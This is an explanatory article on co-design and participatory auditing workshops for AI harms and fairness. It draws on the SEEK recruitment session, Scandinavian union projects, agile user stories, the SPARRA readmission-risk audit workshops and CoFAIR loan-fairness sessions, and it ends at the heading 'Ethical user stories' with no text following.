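# Co-design workshops for identifying AI harms: user stories, prioritisation boards and fairness concerns

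## What is a co-design workshop on AI harms, and where does the method come from?

A co-design workshop on AI harms is a facilitated session in which people who build, run, use or live with an AI system work out how it might hurt someone and which harms to deal with first. The method builds on the idea, developed by Scandinavian trade unions, that people should help design the computer systems they work under. Its cards and ranked lists come from agile software development, a family of methods for building software in short cycles. Researchers have run such workshops on systems for hiring, microlending, web search and care work.

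*Diversity and Inclusion in AI for Recruitment* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2024) describes a co-design workshop at the Melbourne head office of SEEK, an online job marketplace in the Asia-Pacific region. Researchers from Australia's national science agency ran the session. The participants were SEEK employees who worked as product owners (who decide what a software team builds next), data scientists or specialists in responsible-AI governance. They discussed two systems. One writes short summaries of job advertisements. The other, the "Strong Applicant Badge", compares a job-seeker's profile with an advertisement and tells the job-seeker when the match looks strong. The participants wrote one-sentence requests on a Miro board, an online whiteboard, and then voted on them with thumbs-up marks.

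The published snapshot of the board shows fifteen requests about the summariser. The most popular, with six votes, is written in the voice of an employer who wants a summary that attracts a diverse range of candidates. Four votes went to a job-seeker's request to personalise the summaries, three to a request from a person with a disability who wants the relevant information in the summary so as not to read every advertisement in full, and one to a request from a mother who needs work that fits around school hours. Nobody attended as a job-seeker, and SEEK's staff wrote these requests on behalf of other people. The votes therefore reflect what the staff thought important, and disabled job-seekers might have ranked the requests differently.

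### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example from SEEK |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A setback to the interests of a person or group, caused by how people design, deploy or use an AI system | A job-seeker sees no badge and skips a job she could have won |
| Fairness concern | A worry that an AI system treats some people worse than others without good reason, in its outcomes or its procedure | The badge might appear less often for First Nations candidates than for others who suit the job equally well |
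| Stakeholder | Anyone who builds, runs, uses or feels the effects of an AI system | A data scientist, an employer, a job-seeker |
| Decision subject | A person about whom an AI system makes or informs a decision, whether or not that person uses it | The job-seeker whose profile the badge model assesses |
| Co-design workshop | A facilitated session in which stakeholders work with researchers or developers to shape a system or how they assess it | The session in Melbourne |
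| User story | A short requirement in the form "As a [role], I want [goal], so that [reason]" | As an immigrant, I want to see the visa rules, so that I can skip jobs closed to me |
| Prioritisation board | A shared wall, sheet or online canvas on which participants place, rate or vote on harms to rank them | The Miro board with its thumbs-up counts |

The SEEK board ranked wishes rather than harms, so a reader has to infer the harm from each wish. The immigrant's story, for example, implies wasted hours or an application that never had a chance.

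*ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating AI harms, distinguishes active stakeholders, who specify, build, deploy or operate a system, from passive stakeholders, who may feel its effects without contributing to it. Under this definition, decision subjects are passive stakeholders, and the Melbourne workshop included only active ones.

Other workshops recruit different kinds of participants. *We Are the Dirty Hands* (2026) reports on two sessions with 24 professional caregivers (six nursing assistants and 18 personal health aides) about an AI system for monitoring care. The caregivers used prepared design materials as prompts to speculate about the system's good and bad effects and how they would change it. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* describes workshops in which 17 people without AI expertise audited tools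 for health care and education.

### How it differs from other ways of consulting people

It helps to ask of any consultation who sets the questions and what exists at the end of it.

Participants in a co-design workshop make something themselves, such as a set of user stories or a ranked list. In a focus group, they discuss a researcher's questions, and the researcher interprets the transcript. The distinction is not always clear in practice. *AI for All* (2023), the source of the story template that SEEK's staff used, reports two "focus group" exercises in which four experts wrote user stories about face and voice recognition. Because the experts wrote the stories themselves, these exercises were closer to workshops, though they included no outside stakeholders.

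An opinion survey fixes the questions, and usually the possible answers, before anyone responds. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) point out that when polls ask people to rank ready-made options, a person whose preference isn't among them has no way to express it. However, a survey with a large, well-chosen sample can support claims about a population, which a workshop with a dozen people cannot.

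Organisers of a co-design workshop recruit people for their connection to a particular system and give the results to the team behind it. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members of the public at random, so that the group roughly mirrors the range of views in the population. The members hear experts, debate trade-offs, revise their opinions and make recommendations, usually on a policy question from a public body.

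In a technical bias test, experts choose the protected attributes (traits such as sex or race) and a fairness metric, a number that compares how a system treats different groups. They then calculate the metric on data, so the result measures a gap that somebody already thought to look for. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), a study of 18 people in a credit-rating scenario, starts from the criticism that these predefined choices often miss what the people subject to the decisions consider fair.

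In red-teaming, testers attack a system within a brief usually set by the developer or another commissioning body, and record the inputs that made it misbehave. But many harms can occur without an attacker. For example, SEEK's staff discussed how a missing badge might put a candidate off applying, which can happen even when the badge works as intended.

Participatory auditing is closely related to co-design and often uses the same exercises. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), a workshop study of search rankings, distinguishes it from participatory design by intent. Participatory design uses people's input to improve a system, while a participatory audit judges an existing system against standards the participants set, in order to hold someone accountable.

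### The trade-union line

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to start its own research on new technology. The project became known by the union's initials, NJMF. *Scandinavian Design*, a history by Ehn, who was a researcher on two of the later projects, describes a conventional initial plan in which researchers and union staff would investigate computer-based planning systems while local unions at four workplaces acted as reference groups. The union people then found that they could not apply the findings to their daily work, so the local unions began choosing the problems, with the researchers supporting them. Groups of workers met at least twice a week, for two or three hours, and started with problems that everyone on the shop floor knew.

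The best-known results were a local "data agreement" in early 1974 and a national one in April 1975, which regulated the introduction of computer systems. The national agreement required management to inform shop stewards before putting decisions into effect, in language that non-specialists could follow, and to give them access to the documentation.

The Swedish DEMOS project, which began in 1975, shows most clearly why it matters who sets the questions. The State Railways wanted a planning system called ISA-KLAR for a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. It would split repair work into small, timed steps, such as fetching two tools, going to the carriage, crawling into position and removing the cotter pin. Management gave the union seats on its project groups, but how the shop would plan its work in future was never on the agenda. After two years, the union formed its own 14-person investigation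 group and asked the DEMOS researchers to check the timings. The union and the researchers came to agree that the main threat was the loss of skilled work and that the timings were a side issue. The union demanded a halt to ISA-KLAR until the two sides had an agreement on its design and use. Management officially accepted this, and repair workers drew up an alternative in which teams rotated jobs and planned their own work.

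Ehn says openly that the researchers deliberately took the workers' side. They rejected the view that conflicts at work are misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up. From 1977, a Swedish act helped by obliging employers to negotiate with the local union before major changes in production, but employers could still make the decision themselves if the talks failed.

The practice of giving workshop participants things to handle and rearrange owes more to UTOPIA, a project on newspaper page make-up that started in 1981 with the Nordic graphic workers' unions. The researchers first tried to explain their ideas with diagrams of information flow, but the graphic workers could do little with them. Mock-ups worked much better. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues recall in *Co-operative Design* that they used wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer and picture sequences pasted on the walls, which let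 five union members act out the job and show what they needed.

UTOPIA's record is mixed. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, note that newspapers tested a pilot system, but the vendor ran short of capital before finishing the commercial product, which never went into use. Their more serious objection is that the project strengthened one craft at the expense of the women who typed text in the same trade, so it did not give every group a voice. They also saw the research tradition drifting from politics towards ethics. UTOPIA's own researchers conceded something similar in 2000, writing that they had become "more of designers than of politicians".

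That drift explains why the method is called co-design, which Delgado and colleagues define as creative cooperation between stakeholders and designers throughout a design process. Co-design is closely related to participatory design but typically lacks its explicit politics and focuses on a particular product. In most of the 80 participatory AI papers that Delgado and colleagues surveyed, participants advised on details but did not make the main decisions. The same was true of the SEEK workshop. Its participants recommended to project leaders, among other things, that SEEK look beyond gender when monitoring who sees the badge, but they gained nothing like the Örebro union's standing to demand a halt.

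### The software line

Kent Beck, a programmer, introduced the user story at Chrysler's C3 project in 1997, according to the timeline in Scrum Enterprise's *User Story's Story*. He made it part of Extreme Programming, an early agile method. He wanted conversation to replace long written specifications. Fowler (2013) writes in *User Story* that the essence of a story fits on a single note card, and that until developers are ready to build it, it needs only enough detail for someone to set its priority. Agile Alliance's *User Stories* traces the first written description to 1998, when stories were "game pieces" in a "planning game". Teams still settle their schedules by moving cards around by hand. A team at the London company Connextra came up with the familiar "As a..., I want..." wording in 2001.

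So ranking was built into the card from the start. In Scrum, another agile method, the cards go into a product backlog, which *What is a Product Backlog?* defines as an ordered list of what the product needs and the team's only source of work. The product owner is accountable for the order. *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) states that the product owner "is one person, not a committee", and that anyone who wants a different order has to convince that person.

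A co-design workshop uses the same cards and ranking, but a group writes and ranks the stories. The product owner still decides which ones to act on, so a story can top the board with six votes and wait indefinitely. Stimson and Raper (2024), in *Participatory AI*, try to join the two traditions by shifting some of this authority to end users. They would involve end users in most stages of development and let them, instead of the product owner, judge whether the product meets its requirements. This is a proposal, illustrated with an imagined website, and it leaves open how a company would work under such a rule.

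### Why fairness researchers took it up

Suppose the badge model looks at two groups of 100 job-seekers. The advertised job suits 60 people in group A and 30 in group B. A model that makes no mistakes gives the badge to exactly those people, so members of A see it twice as often. The team could equalise the rates at 45 badges each, but then at least 15 suitable people in A go without a badge, and at least 15 people in B get one for a job that does not suit them. Deciding which gap is unfair takes more than these numbers, because it depends on what the badge is for and on whether the difference between 60 and 30 itself reflects past injustice. The label "suitable" may also reflect old prejudice. SEEK's staff noticed a similar problem with the summariser. Its developers score it by how well it reproduces summaries that people wrote, so it can learn those people's biases.

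A development team can make the choice itself, and the law makes part of it by forbidding some kinds of unequal treatment. The rest is a value judgement on which reasonable people differ. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) adopt the description of fairness as an "essentially contested concept", with no single agreed definition, and observe that many scholars avoid the difficulty by using one of a handful of standard measures. They studied Kiva, a nonprofit through which individuals lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Kiva recommends loans that match a lender's known preferences, because that keeps money moving, but it also encourages lenders to spread their money across other kinds of loan. Employees who deal with lenders, borrowers or local lending partners come to understand fairness differently,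 and the researchers brought together nine of them from five departments to work through the trade-offs.

Delgado and colleagues distinguish two reasons for holding such a session. The instrumental reason is that participation leads to better results, though "better" can mean closer to people's needs or more profitable. The normative reason is that people affected by a system should have a say in it, regardless of the effect on the product. A workshop with only staff can serve the instrumental purpose quite well, but it does little for the normative one unless the staff are the people affected.

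The union tradition rested mainly on the normative reason, and some of its followers want to revive it for AI. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, argue that AI now threatens intellectual work much as earlier automation threatened skilled trades, and that the same democratic principles should apply. Training a large general-purpose model costs too much for any community process to realistically take part, so they focus mainly on the systems that organisations build on top of such models, like a job site's summariser or a hospital's triage tool. For England's health service, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2022), in *Algorithmic impact assessment*, recommended a participatory process to the NHS AI Lab. A team that wants access to a national store of medical images would first write down the likely effects of its system, and would later attend a workshop where participants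 could ask questions and pass judgement.

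## How is a series of workshops run, from recruitment to results?

Between 24 October and 18 December 2024, a team led from the University of Glasgow held three workshops about SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission). NHS Scotland uses SPARRA to estimate how likely a person is to enter hospital as an emergency within the next year, and health professionals use the estimates in their work. *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the series from the recruitment posters to the final sketches of software screens.

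The workshops belong to PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies), a 47-month project of seven universities that began in May 2024. Its researchers are building "workbenches", software that people without AI expertise can use to audit an AI system. They therefore asked participants how somebody should audit SPARRA, rather than how to redesign it.

### Recruitment and pay

The team advertised with posters, on social media and through the mailing lists of local community organisations. Ninety-six people responded. The team chose 12, aged 20 to 74, aiming for as much variety as possible and giving priority to people from under-represented and marginalised groups. Ten of the 12 returned for the second workshop and nine for the third. Participants received £40 for each two-hour session, a total of £1,240 for the 31 attendances.

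Choosing for variety makes sense with so few places. Suppose that five of the 96 applicants used wheelchairs. A random draw of 12 would have missed all five about half the time, and the group might never have heard about the problems they face. But a group chosen for variety can't represent Scottish patients in general. The team could also choose only from people who had seen the advertisement and liked the idea.

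Losing even a few participants matters, because each session had a different task. The two people who missed the second workshop had helped to name the harms but had no say in ranking them.

### Workshop 1: the impact matrix

The facilitators began with general questions about auditing: when a system like SPARRA should be audited, what the auditors would need to know, and who they should be. Participants wanted continuous audits, especially before release and at every major change. They also wanted auditors to see a lot of information, including the policies on privacy, sustainability and transparency, and details about the data and the system's performance. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues treated this as a design problem for the software, since receiving all of that at once would probably overwhelm a person without technical knowledge.

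Participants then filled in an impact assessment matrix, a grid for recording who would be affected by SPARRA's scores and whether each effect was good or bad. They might list the chance to arrange help in time as a good effect for a patient's daughter, and a worrying phone call about a hospital stay that never happens as a bad effect for the patient. The matrix gets participants to consider everyone involved before they focus on one concern, and they can list both good and bad effects for the same group.

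The facilitators then collected the negative entries as a list of potential harms, and the groups discussed how an auditor could evaluate them. The ranking that followed excluded the positive entries. This was a reasonable choice for a project about harm, though participants in the wider study later objected to it.

Finally, participants created 17 personas of auditors. A persona is a profile of a made-up person that designers use to keep a type of user in mind while they work. Across the stages of development, participants wanted to involve members of the public, regulators and the people who own the process that the system serves. After less than two hours on the subject, they proposed mostly auditors from outside the organisation that runs the system, a preference that was as much about power as about expertise.

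### From a pile of entries to seven harms

Before the second workshop, the facilitators condensed the negative entries into seven harms. Merging entries affects the ranking. For example, three groups might write "wrong score because the patient rarely sees a doctor", "wrong score because the patient has just moved here" and "wrong score because the record is out of date". If a facilitator merges these, nearly everybody will find the resulting broad harm likely, whereas the separate, narrower harms will probably each be rated lower. As an easy safeguard, facilitators can show participants the original entries under each merged harm and let them split it again before they rate anything.

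The ten participants rated each of the seven harms for likelihood and impact. Separate ratings help distinguish common, mostly harmless problems, such as a slightly wrong score, from rare but devastating ones, such as a leak of medical records. In the third workshop, participants asked for the same two ratings in the audit software, so they seem to have found them usable, although they had not tried an alternative.

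Members of the public know from experience how bad a late diagnosis is, but they have much less to go on when they estimate the likelihood that SPARRA gets a score wrong. The facilitators introduced the measures already used to assess SPARRA's performance and fairness only after the rating. There is a case for that order, because figures from the developers could steer people towards the harms that the developers already track. However, it meant that the likelihood ratings were mostly informed guesses.

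Participants rated one harm clearly more important than the other six: "Inaccurate scores for patients with low resource access can lead to untimely diagnoses". That gap is the useful result. The order of the other six means little, because their ratings were fairly close and a change of mind by one of the ten raters can reorder them. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues print only the top-rated harm, so readers can't check whether it rated highest partly because its wording was broader than the rest.

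### The attempt to devise measures

The second half of the session was harder. The facilitators explained what a measure is and how an auditor uses one as a criterion. Participants then tried to devise measures for the top harm, first alone and then in groups.

The one-sentence harm describes a chain of events. A patient has little money, or no car, or can't take time off work. She seldom sees a doctor, so her medical record contains little information. SPARRA uses that record and gives her a score that is too low. Nobody follows up, and an illness goes unnoticed until late. The participants stated part of this chain when they assumed that patients with low resource access leave too little data in the system, which makes their scores inaccurate. They never defined "resource access", which could mean money, transport or a surgery with free appointments, and each meaning covers different patients.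 This fits the researchers' general finding that participants articulated harms fairly easily but not very precisely or concisely.

The participants mostly proposed parity, the requirement that some number be the same for two groups. One proposal was to compare the average SPARRA score of patients with low resource access with that of everyone else. This comparison is easy to explain and calculate, but it can give the wrong answer, as some invented figures show. Suppose that each group has 1,000 patients, and that over the next year 200 patients with low access and 100 of the others enter hospital as emergencies.

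| Records of low-access patients | Average score, low access | Average score, everyone else | Gap between averages | Emergency admissions, low access | Emergency admissions, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Complete | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |

With thin records, the averages are equal and SPARRA passes, although it has missed half of the risk in the low-access group, which is the failure the participants were worried about. With complete records, the scores match what happens to both groups, and SPARRA fails. Comparing average scores only works as a test if the two groups are equally likely to need emergency care, and people who struggle to see a doctor may well be more likely to need it.

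A better test would compare the scores with the actual admissions within each group. In the top row, this would reveal the problem, because the scores forecast 100 admissions and there were 200. Even this test covers only the first half of the harm. It can't show whether anyone was diagnosed late, and it misses people who were seriously ill but never reached a hospital.

The participants wanted to use income or employment status as a stand-in for resource access, but SPARRA doesn't use either, and the underlying data don't record them. Nobody could have calculated the measure, however well they had worded it. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues conclude that auditors should report such gaps, and that developers might have to collect more data before an audit can continue. Collecting it would be difficult, because asking patients about their income raises privacy problems, and the people who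 have least contact with the health service are probably the least likely to answer.

The researchers report that participants took considerable time to devise measures and that the measures often had no direct link to the harm. Participants had only a short introduction, part of a two-hour session and almost nothing to start from. Many professionals would also struggle under those conditions, so the results don't prove that lay people can't devise measures.

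### Workshop 3: sketching the screens

In the last session, the nine remaining participants worked out what users of a software tool for auditing SPARRA would see. The facilitators used low-fidelity prototyping, which means working with rough mock-ups that are easy to change. Groups discussed which screens they needed, what should be on them and what order they should come in.

The groups produced much the same sequence, though some swapped a few screens or added extra ones. An auditor would specify harms, rate them, attach measures to them, run the tests and look at the results. Participants asked for worked examples and full definitions of the measures, which is unsurprising given their experience in the second workshop. They also wanted to see how far the audit had got and which data lay behind each result, and they thought the auditor should set the threshold at which a system passes.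 In the parity example, that would mean deciding whether a gap of two points is acceptable, which is at least as consequential as choosing the measure.

They also asked for a ready-made taxonomy of harms, meaning a sorted list of the types of harm that researchers already know about. Such a list would help people who are stuck and make vague wording more precise. It could also narrow the results, because someone who starts from a list of 30 harms will tend to tick the ones that look familiar, and patients were brought in to raise what the experts hadn't thought of. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues leave open which taxonomies to use and how.

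### The wider study

The evidence on that question comes from a larger study that covers SPARRA and a second system, the School Attachment Monitor (SAM). SAM, a prototype from the University of Glasgow, analyses recordings of children aged five to nine completing a storytelling exercise. It is designed to help psychologists and psychiatrists recognise insecure attachment, a troubled bond between a child and a caregiver. The 17 participants were patient representatives, teachers and parents, who spoke for the children SAM assesses because the children did not take part.

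*Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants identified impacts missing from current taxonomies of risks and harms. How much this matters depends on how detailed the taxonomies are, because a category as broad as "unfair treatment" covers almost anything. Still, it is a good reason to let participants write their own list before they see a taxonomy, which can then serve as a check for anything they forgot.

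Eva Fringi, one of the study's two first authors, adds in the University of Glasgow's account that some of the participants' points seemed not to have occurred to the applications' developers. This is her impression, and a firmer test would compare the participants' list with the developers' record of the risks they had considered.

Participants also objected to the audit's initial focus on risks and harms, and wanted it to record benefits too. If a SPARRA score sent a nurse to the wrong patient one time in five, whether that was tolerable would depend on what the other four visits achieved. A board that lists only harms would leave out that information.

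Participants also objected to having to mark each aspect of a system as a pass or a fail. They found this constraining and suggested a third option for impacts that don't fit either. In SPARRA, for example, a phone call after a high score could reassure one patient and frighten another, and no threshold settles whether the call is a good thing. The suggestion partly conflicts with the threshold that participants had asked for in the SPARRA workshops, since a threshold produces a pass or a fail. Auditors can meet both requests if they keep thresholds for things they can count, such as a gap in error rates, and use the third verdict elsewhere. The risk is that auditors may choose the third verdict because it is more comfortable, and a team that receives ten ambiguous verdicts has no clear reason to change anything. Perhaps an auditor who chooses it should have to write down what evidence would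 settle the matter.

Measurement was again difficult, and participants found it daunting. But Fringi reports that they responded well to step-by-step prompts and to examples of measures others had used. So the difficulty in the SPARRA workshops may have had as much to do with the format as with the participants. The published summaries don't compare groups with and without prompts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

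Every participant felt strongly that the people an AI system affects should help to develop it, ideally from the design stage onwards. Volunteers for a study of participation are likely to favour it, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the public thinks. Their more specific conditions are more useful to an organiser. They wanted a clear explanation of what the system is for and to know who was running the audit. The second condition is especially relevant to SAM, because the university that built the prototype also leads the project auditing it.

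### Where the results went

The workshops fed into a free audit tool. According to the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026), the team released it in February 2026 as PHAWM's first public outcome, after co-design workshops in health and cultural heritage. To run an audit, an organisation describes its AI system in plain language, then invites users and people affected by its decisions to take part. Participants identify impacts, create measures for them and judge whether the system meets their criteria. The organisation then collects the results and can draw up an action plan.

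Much of this resembles the SPARRA sessions, and the tool covers positive as well as negative impacts, as participants had wanted. As the university described the tool at its launch, each participant still gave a system either a pass or a fail, with no third verdict. The team was still refining the tool at that point.

A December 2024 session with heritage professionals, described by Bartliff, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI for Cultural Heritage*, followed the same pattern as the health workshops. The participants considered generative AI that enriches the descriptions in their catalogues. They sorted their concerns into categories, rated the risks, developed audit scenarios and sketched screens.

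PHAWM researchers O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson now avoid the word "harm" as too subjective, and in *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing* they write about "events" instead. An event is something that an AI application triggers, that may affect someone and that has measures attached to it. Auditors can rate its likelihood and size and mark it as positive or negative, so the term covers benefits as well as harms. But if an event must have a measure, a harm that nobody can measure yet is not an event, and this was nearly true of the participants' top harm in the SPARRA results. A team that adopts this vocabulary needs somewhere else to record such harms, or it will lose the ones that are hardest to see in existing data.

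In 2025, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues listed their next steps as consulting other possible auditors, such as family doctors, comparing the harms with existing taxonomies, and building and testing the tools. They did not list a change to SPARRA. The participants' six hours of work improved the means of auditing, as intended, but a patient who joined hoping for a fairer score would have had to wait.

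### An earlier protocol with invented loan applicants

Some years earlier, Simone Stumpf, who leads PHAWM, had worked on a related method called CoFAIR ("Co-designing Fair AI InteRactions"), described in *Design Methods for Artificial Intelligence Fairness and Transparency* (Stumpf, Strappelli and colleagues, 2021). She and her colleagues recommend workshops of three to six people, with separate workshops for groups whose background or tasks differ, and a larger evaluation at the end. They tried the method on software that lets people explore whether an AI system's loan decisions are fair. Twelve members of the public took part online: three in the USA, five in the UK and four in Japan. Each country had two two-hour sessions, three weeks apart, and the pay was again £40 or the local equivalent. A later round involved loan officers and data scientists.

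The CoFAIR workshops differed most from the SPARRA series in the material participants worked with. After discussing their own experiences of unfair decisions, CoFAIR participants looked at four fictional loan applications designed by the researchers. In the British and American version, the system gives Mark Benson, a homeowner with a very good credit score, a small loan for a used car, but turns down Jennifer Clary, whose details are very similar. It also turns down Sadia Mohammed, who has a low income, a part-time job and a low credit score, but gives a loan to Kwame Odejima, who looks risky too. For Japan, the researchers changed only the names, currency and dates.

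For each case, participants discussed whether the decision was fair, why, and what else they would need to know. A person who can't define fairness can still see that something seems wrong in the decisions about Benson and Clary, and can point to the detail responsible. Concrete cases are therefore a good remedy for the vague wording that caused problems in the SPARRA workshops. However, the researchers choose the cases, and with them most of the problems that participants are likely to notice. For example, participants will raise an apparent difference in treatment between a man and a woman because the researchers included it. An open matrix gives people more room to raise harms the organisers hadn't considered.

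CoFAIR's organisers also did more of the drawing themselves. Stumpf and colleagues write that participants are "often too timid to sketch", so two researchers went through the recordings of the first session and turned what people had looked for into clickable screens, which the participants tested in the second session. This is probably quicker and gives tidier screens, but the screens depend on how the researchers interpreted what participants said, as the merged harms did in the SPARRA series. The participants could at least see the result and object to it.

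The team then ran a larger evaluation to address a common complaint that co-designed products suit only the few people who helped make them. They recruited 388 people through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, and paid them £3.50 for about half an hour. Participants used an improved version of the software to judge a system built on 1,000 loan decisions from Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank. About two thirds were men, and roughly half had programming experience and some familiarity with AI, machine learning or statistics, so they weren't representative of bank customers either. This kind of test can show how other people use software that the 12 people helped shape. To find out whether others share the same worries about fairness, the team would have to ask a larger sample about those worries directly. The SPARRA researchers could do this quite cheaply with their seven harms.

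### Stories and rankings in the same session

The SPARRA participants worked with matrices, ratings and personas, not user stories. O'Hara and colleagues mention that PHAWM's stakeholder workshops "gathered user stories", but they reproduce none and don't describe anyone ranking them. The SEEK workshop combined user stories with ranking, but only to rank wishes that staff had written. In the SPARRA series, members of the public ranked harms, but nobody had written the harms as requests that a developer could act on.

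Once the top harm was clear, the participants could have combined the two in ten minutes by rewriting it, perhaps like this: "As a patient who rarely sees a doctor, I want my score to carry a warning that my record is thin, so that nobody mistakes a low number for good health." This version drops the undefined phrase "low resource access" and describes a warning that the developers could build without knowing anyone's income, because they can count the entries in a record.

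## How does a user story turn a worry into a requirement?

The request for a warning on thin medical records follows the Connextra template, with a role (a patient who rarely sees a doctor), a goal (a warning beside her score) and a reason (so that nobody mistakes a low number for good health). The developers decide how to meet the goal. The reason is most useful when the goal causes problems. If doctors complain that the warnings clutter their screens, the team could hide the score for these patients instead, and anyone can tell from the reason that this would help the patient about as much.

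Writing in the voice of a particular person is harder than it looks. *Designing for the Don't Cares* (2014) describes how a group that included teachers wrote 26 stories about a new computer system for education. The stories were too long for a card, at one paragraph to two pages each. Some teachers found it unnatural to write about an individual and tended to write in abstract terms, partly because they used technology so much that they struggled to describe the details. Still, politicians and civil servants with no technical background could relate to the finished stories. The SPARRA participants, who described harms rather vaguely, might have struggled in the same way, so a facilitator should expect to help with the writing.

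### Card, conversation, confirmation

In *Essential XP*, the programmer Ron Jeffries divides a user story into three parts: card, conversation and confirmation. The card has just enough text to remind everyone what the story is. The customer explains the requirement to the programmers in conversation, mostly aloud, when they estimate the work and again when they schedule it. Confirmation is an acceptance test. At the start of a work cycle, the customer tells the programmers how she will check that they have done what she needs, and at the end they show her the test running.

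Acceptance criteria are the conditions used in that test. According to *Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews* (2026), a team must finish the conversation and write the criteria before it starts building. A common format is "given, when, then": given some context, when somebody does something, then a certain result follows.

A workshop disrupts this arrangement because the people who had the conversation go home and the developers receive the cards. Developers who were not in the room have only the sentence on each card to work from, and they will probably write the acceptance criteria themselves.

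In *Three-C's Revisited*, Jeffries says he would now start with conversation, move on to concrete examples of what the software should do, and perhaps skip the card. He recalls that the C3 team at Chrysler tried a standard card format in about 1998 and decided it was a bad idea. His advice assumes a team that talks to its customer every few days, and workshop participants rarely have that much contact with developers. But it suggests that organisers should send developers some worked cases along with the user stories. The four fictional loan applicants in the CoFAIR workshops would work well, since a developer can run Jennifer Clary's application through the system and check the result.

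### From the SPARRA harm to a test

Nobody at NHS Scotland or in the workshops wrote the following example, which is only an illustration. It starts from the SPARRA participants' top harm, inaccurate scores for patients with low resource access. The first step is to rewrite that harm as the user story about a warning.

The user story now describes the harm through a recognisable person and gives a developer something to build. However, the original harm was partly about inequality, and the story describes only one patient and compares them with no one else. It also does not correct the score. In the parity example, the team could add the warning and mark the story as done, and SPARRA would still forecast only half of the emergency admissions among patients with low access.

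The patient will not see the warning, either. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains that family doctors can look up their patients' SPARRA scores, which NHS Scotland recalculates every month, and may choose to follow up high-risk patients more closely. So the story describes a patient's need, but meeting that need depends on what a doctor does after seeing the score.

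The second step is an acceptance criterion:

> Given a patient with fewer than three entries in her record over the past five years, when a doctor opens her score, then the warning appears next to it.

Two testers who check this will get the same answer, which they could not have done with "low resource access". But the threshold is arbitrary, and a patient with four entries about one sprained ankle gets no warning. Many people also have thin records because they are healthy. If a practice has 1,000 patients with thin records and 900 of them are healthy, its doctors will see nine unnecessary warnings for each useful one, and they may stop reading them.

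A criterion could address the harm more directly, for example by requiring the practice to phone the patient within a month. But meeting it would then depend on the practice's staff, and developers will reasonably object that they can't guarantee it. This is a general difficulty with acceptance criteria for harms, because developers control the software but much of the harm happens after somebody has used it.

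### The INVEST test

Bill Wake made up the acronym INVEST in 2003, in *INVEST in Good Stories, and SMART Tasks*, to help programmers remember what makes a good story. The table applies it to the illustration.

| Letter | What Wake means by it | The warning about thin records |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The story does not overlap with others, so the team can build them in any order | Yes, unless another story proposes to hide unreliable scores |
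| Negotiable | The card captures the essence, and customer and programmer work out the details together | Only if a patient, or someone who can speak for her, takes part |
| Valuable | The customer gets something of value | Only if the health service values what the patient gains |
| Estimable | The team can judge the effort well enough to rank and schedule the story | Yes, counting entries is routine work |
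| Small | The work takes at most a few person-weeks | Probably |
| Testable | The customer understands the wish well enough to write a test for it | Yes, with the criterion above |

Wake writes of a story's value, "We don't care about value to just anybody". He says developers may have legitimate concerns but need to present them so that the customer sees their importance. This advice is sensible when the customer both pays for the software and uses it, but it works badly for a decision subject, whose interests may differ from the customer's. A bank, for instance, may gain nothing from a story that helps a rejected applicant challenge its decision.

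The preference for small, estimable stories can also distort the results of a workshop. Adding a warning is a small task, but correcting SPARRA's scores for people with thin records might require new data and a new model, and nobody could say in advance how long that would take. Wake suggests giving the team a fixed period to investigate stories that are hard to estimate. Organisers who use INVEST to screen harms should do the same, or they will tend to keep the easy remedies and drop the serious problems.

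Wake is more helpful on testing. When a customer can't say how to test a story, he considers three explanations: the story is unclear, it doesn't reflect something the customer values, or the customer just needs help. The SPARRA participants probably needed help, so an organiser would be wrong to drop a worry because the person who raised it can't write a test.

It is also unclear whether fairness fits into a user story at all. *ReqEvolve* (2026), a paper on software that changes itself in response to users' requests, treats user stories as a format for functional requirements, which describe what a system does. Qualities of a whole system, such as its capacity to serve 10,000 people at once, usually go into statements of what the system "shall" do. Fairness is mostly a quality of this kind. But Wake thinks teams can treat such qualities as things to test, and practitioners seem to do something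 similar. Those interviewed for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) described gathering concerns from stakeholders and experts, and using metrics to measure abstract problems such as skewed data. A team could therefore write one fairness condition and add it to the acceptance criteria of every story that affects the score.

A story can satisfy all six letters and still be unfair. An invented example is "As a loan officer, I want the system to mark down applicants from districts with many defaults, so that the bank loses less money." It is small and testable, and the bank would value it. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 27 pairs of software engineering students to prioritise 24 stories about a fictional bank's loan system. The researchers had classed each story as fair,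 unfair or neutral, without telling the students. The pairs generally rejected the unfair stories, and the 13 pairs with at least one LGBTQ member did so more consistently than the other 14.

That difference is weak evidence about diversity, because the researchers decided to compare the pairs by sexual orientation only after the task, when they saw that it divided them into groups of similar size. The pairs may also have differed in other ways. For a workshop organiser, the main lesson is that somebody has to judge how a story would affect people, and that different readers will catch different problems.

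### Ethical user stories

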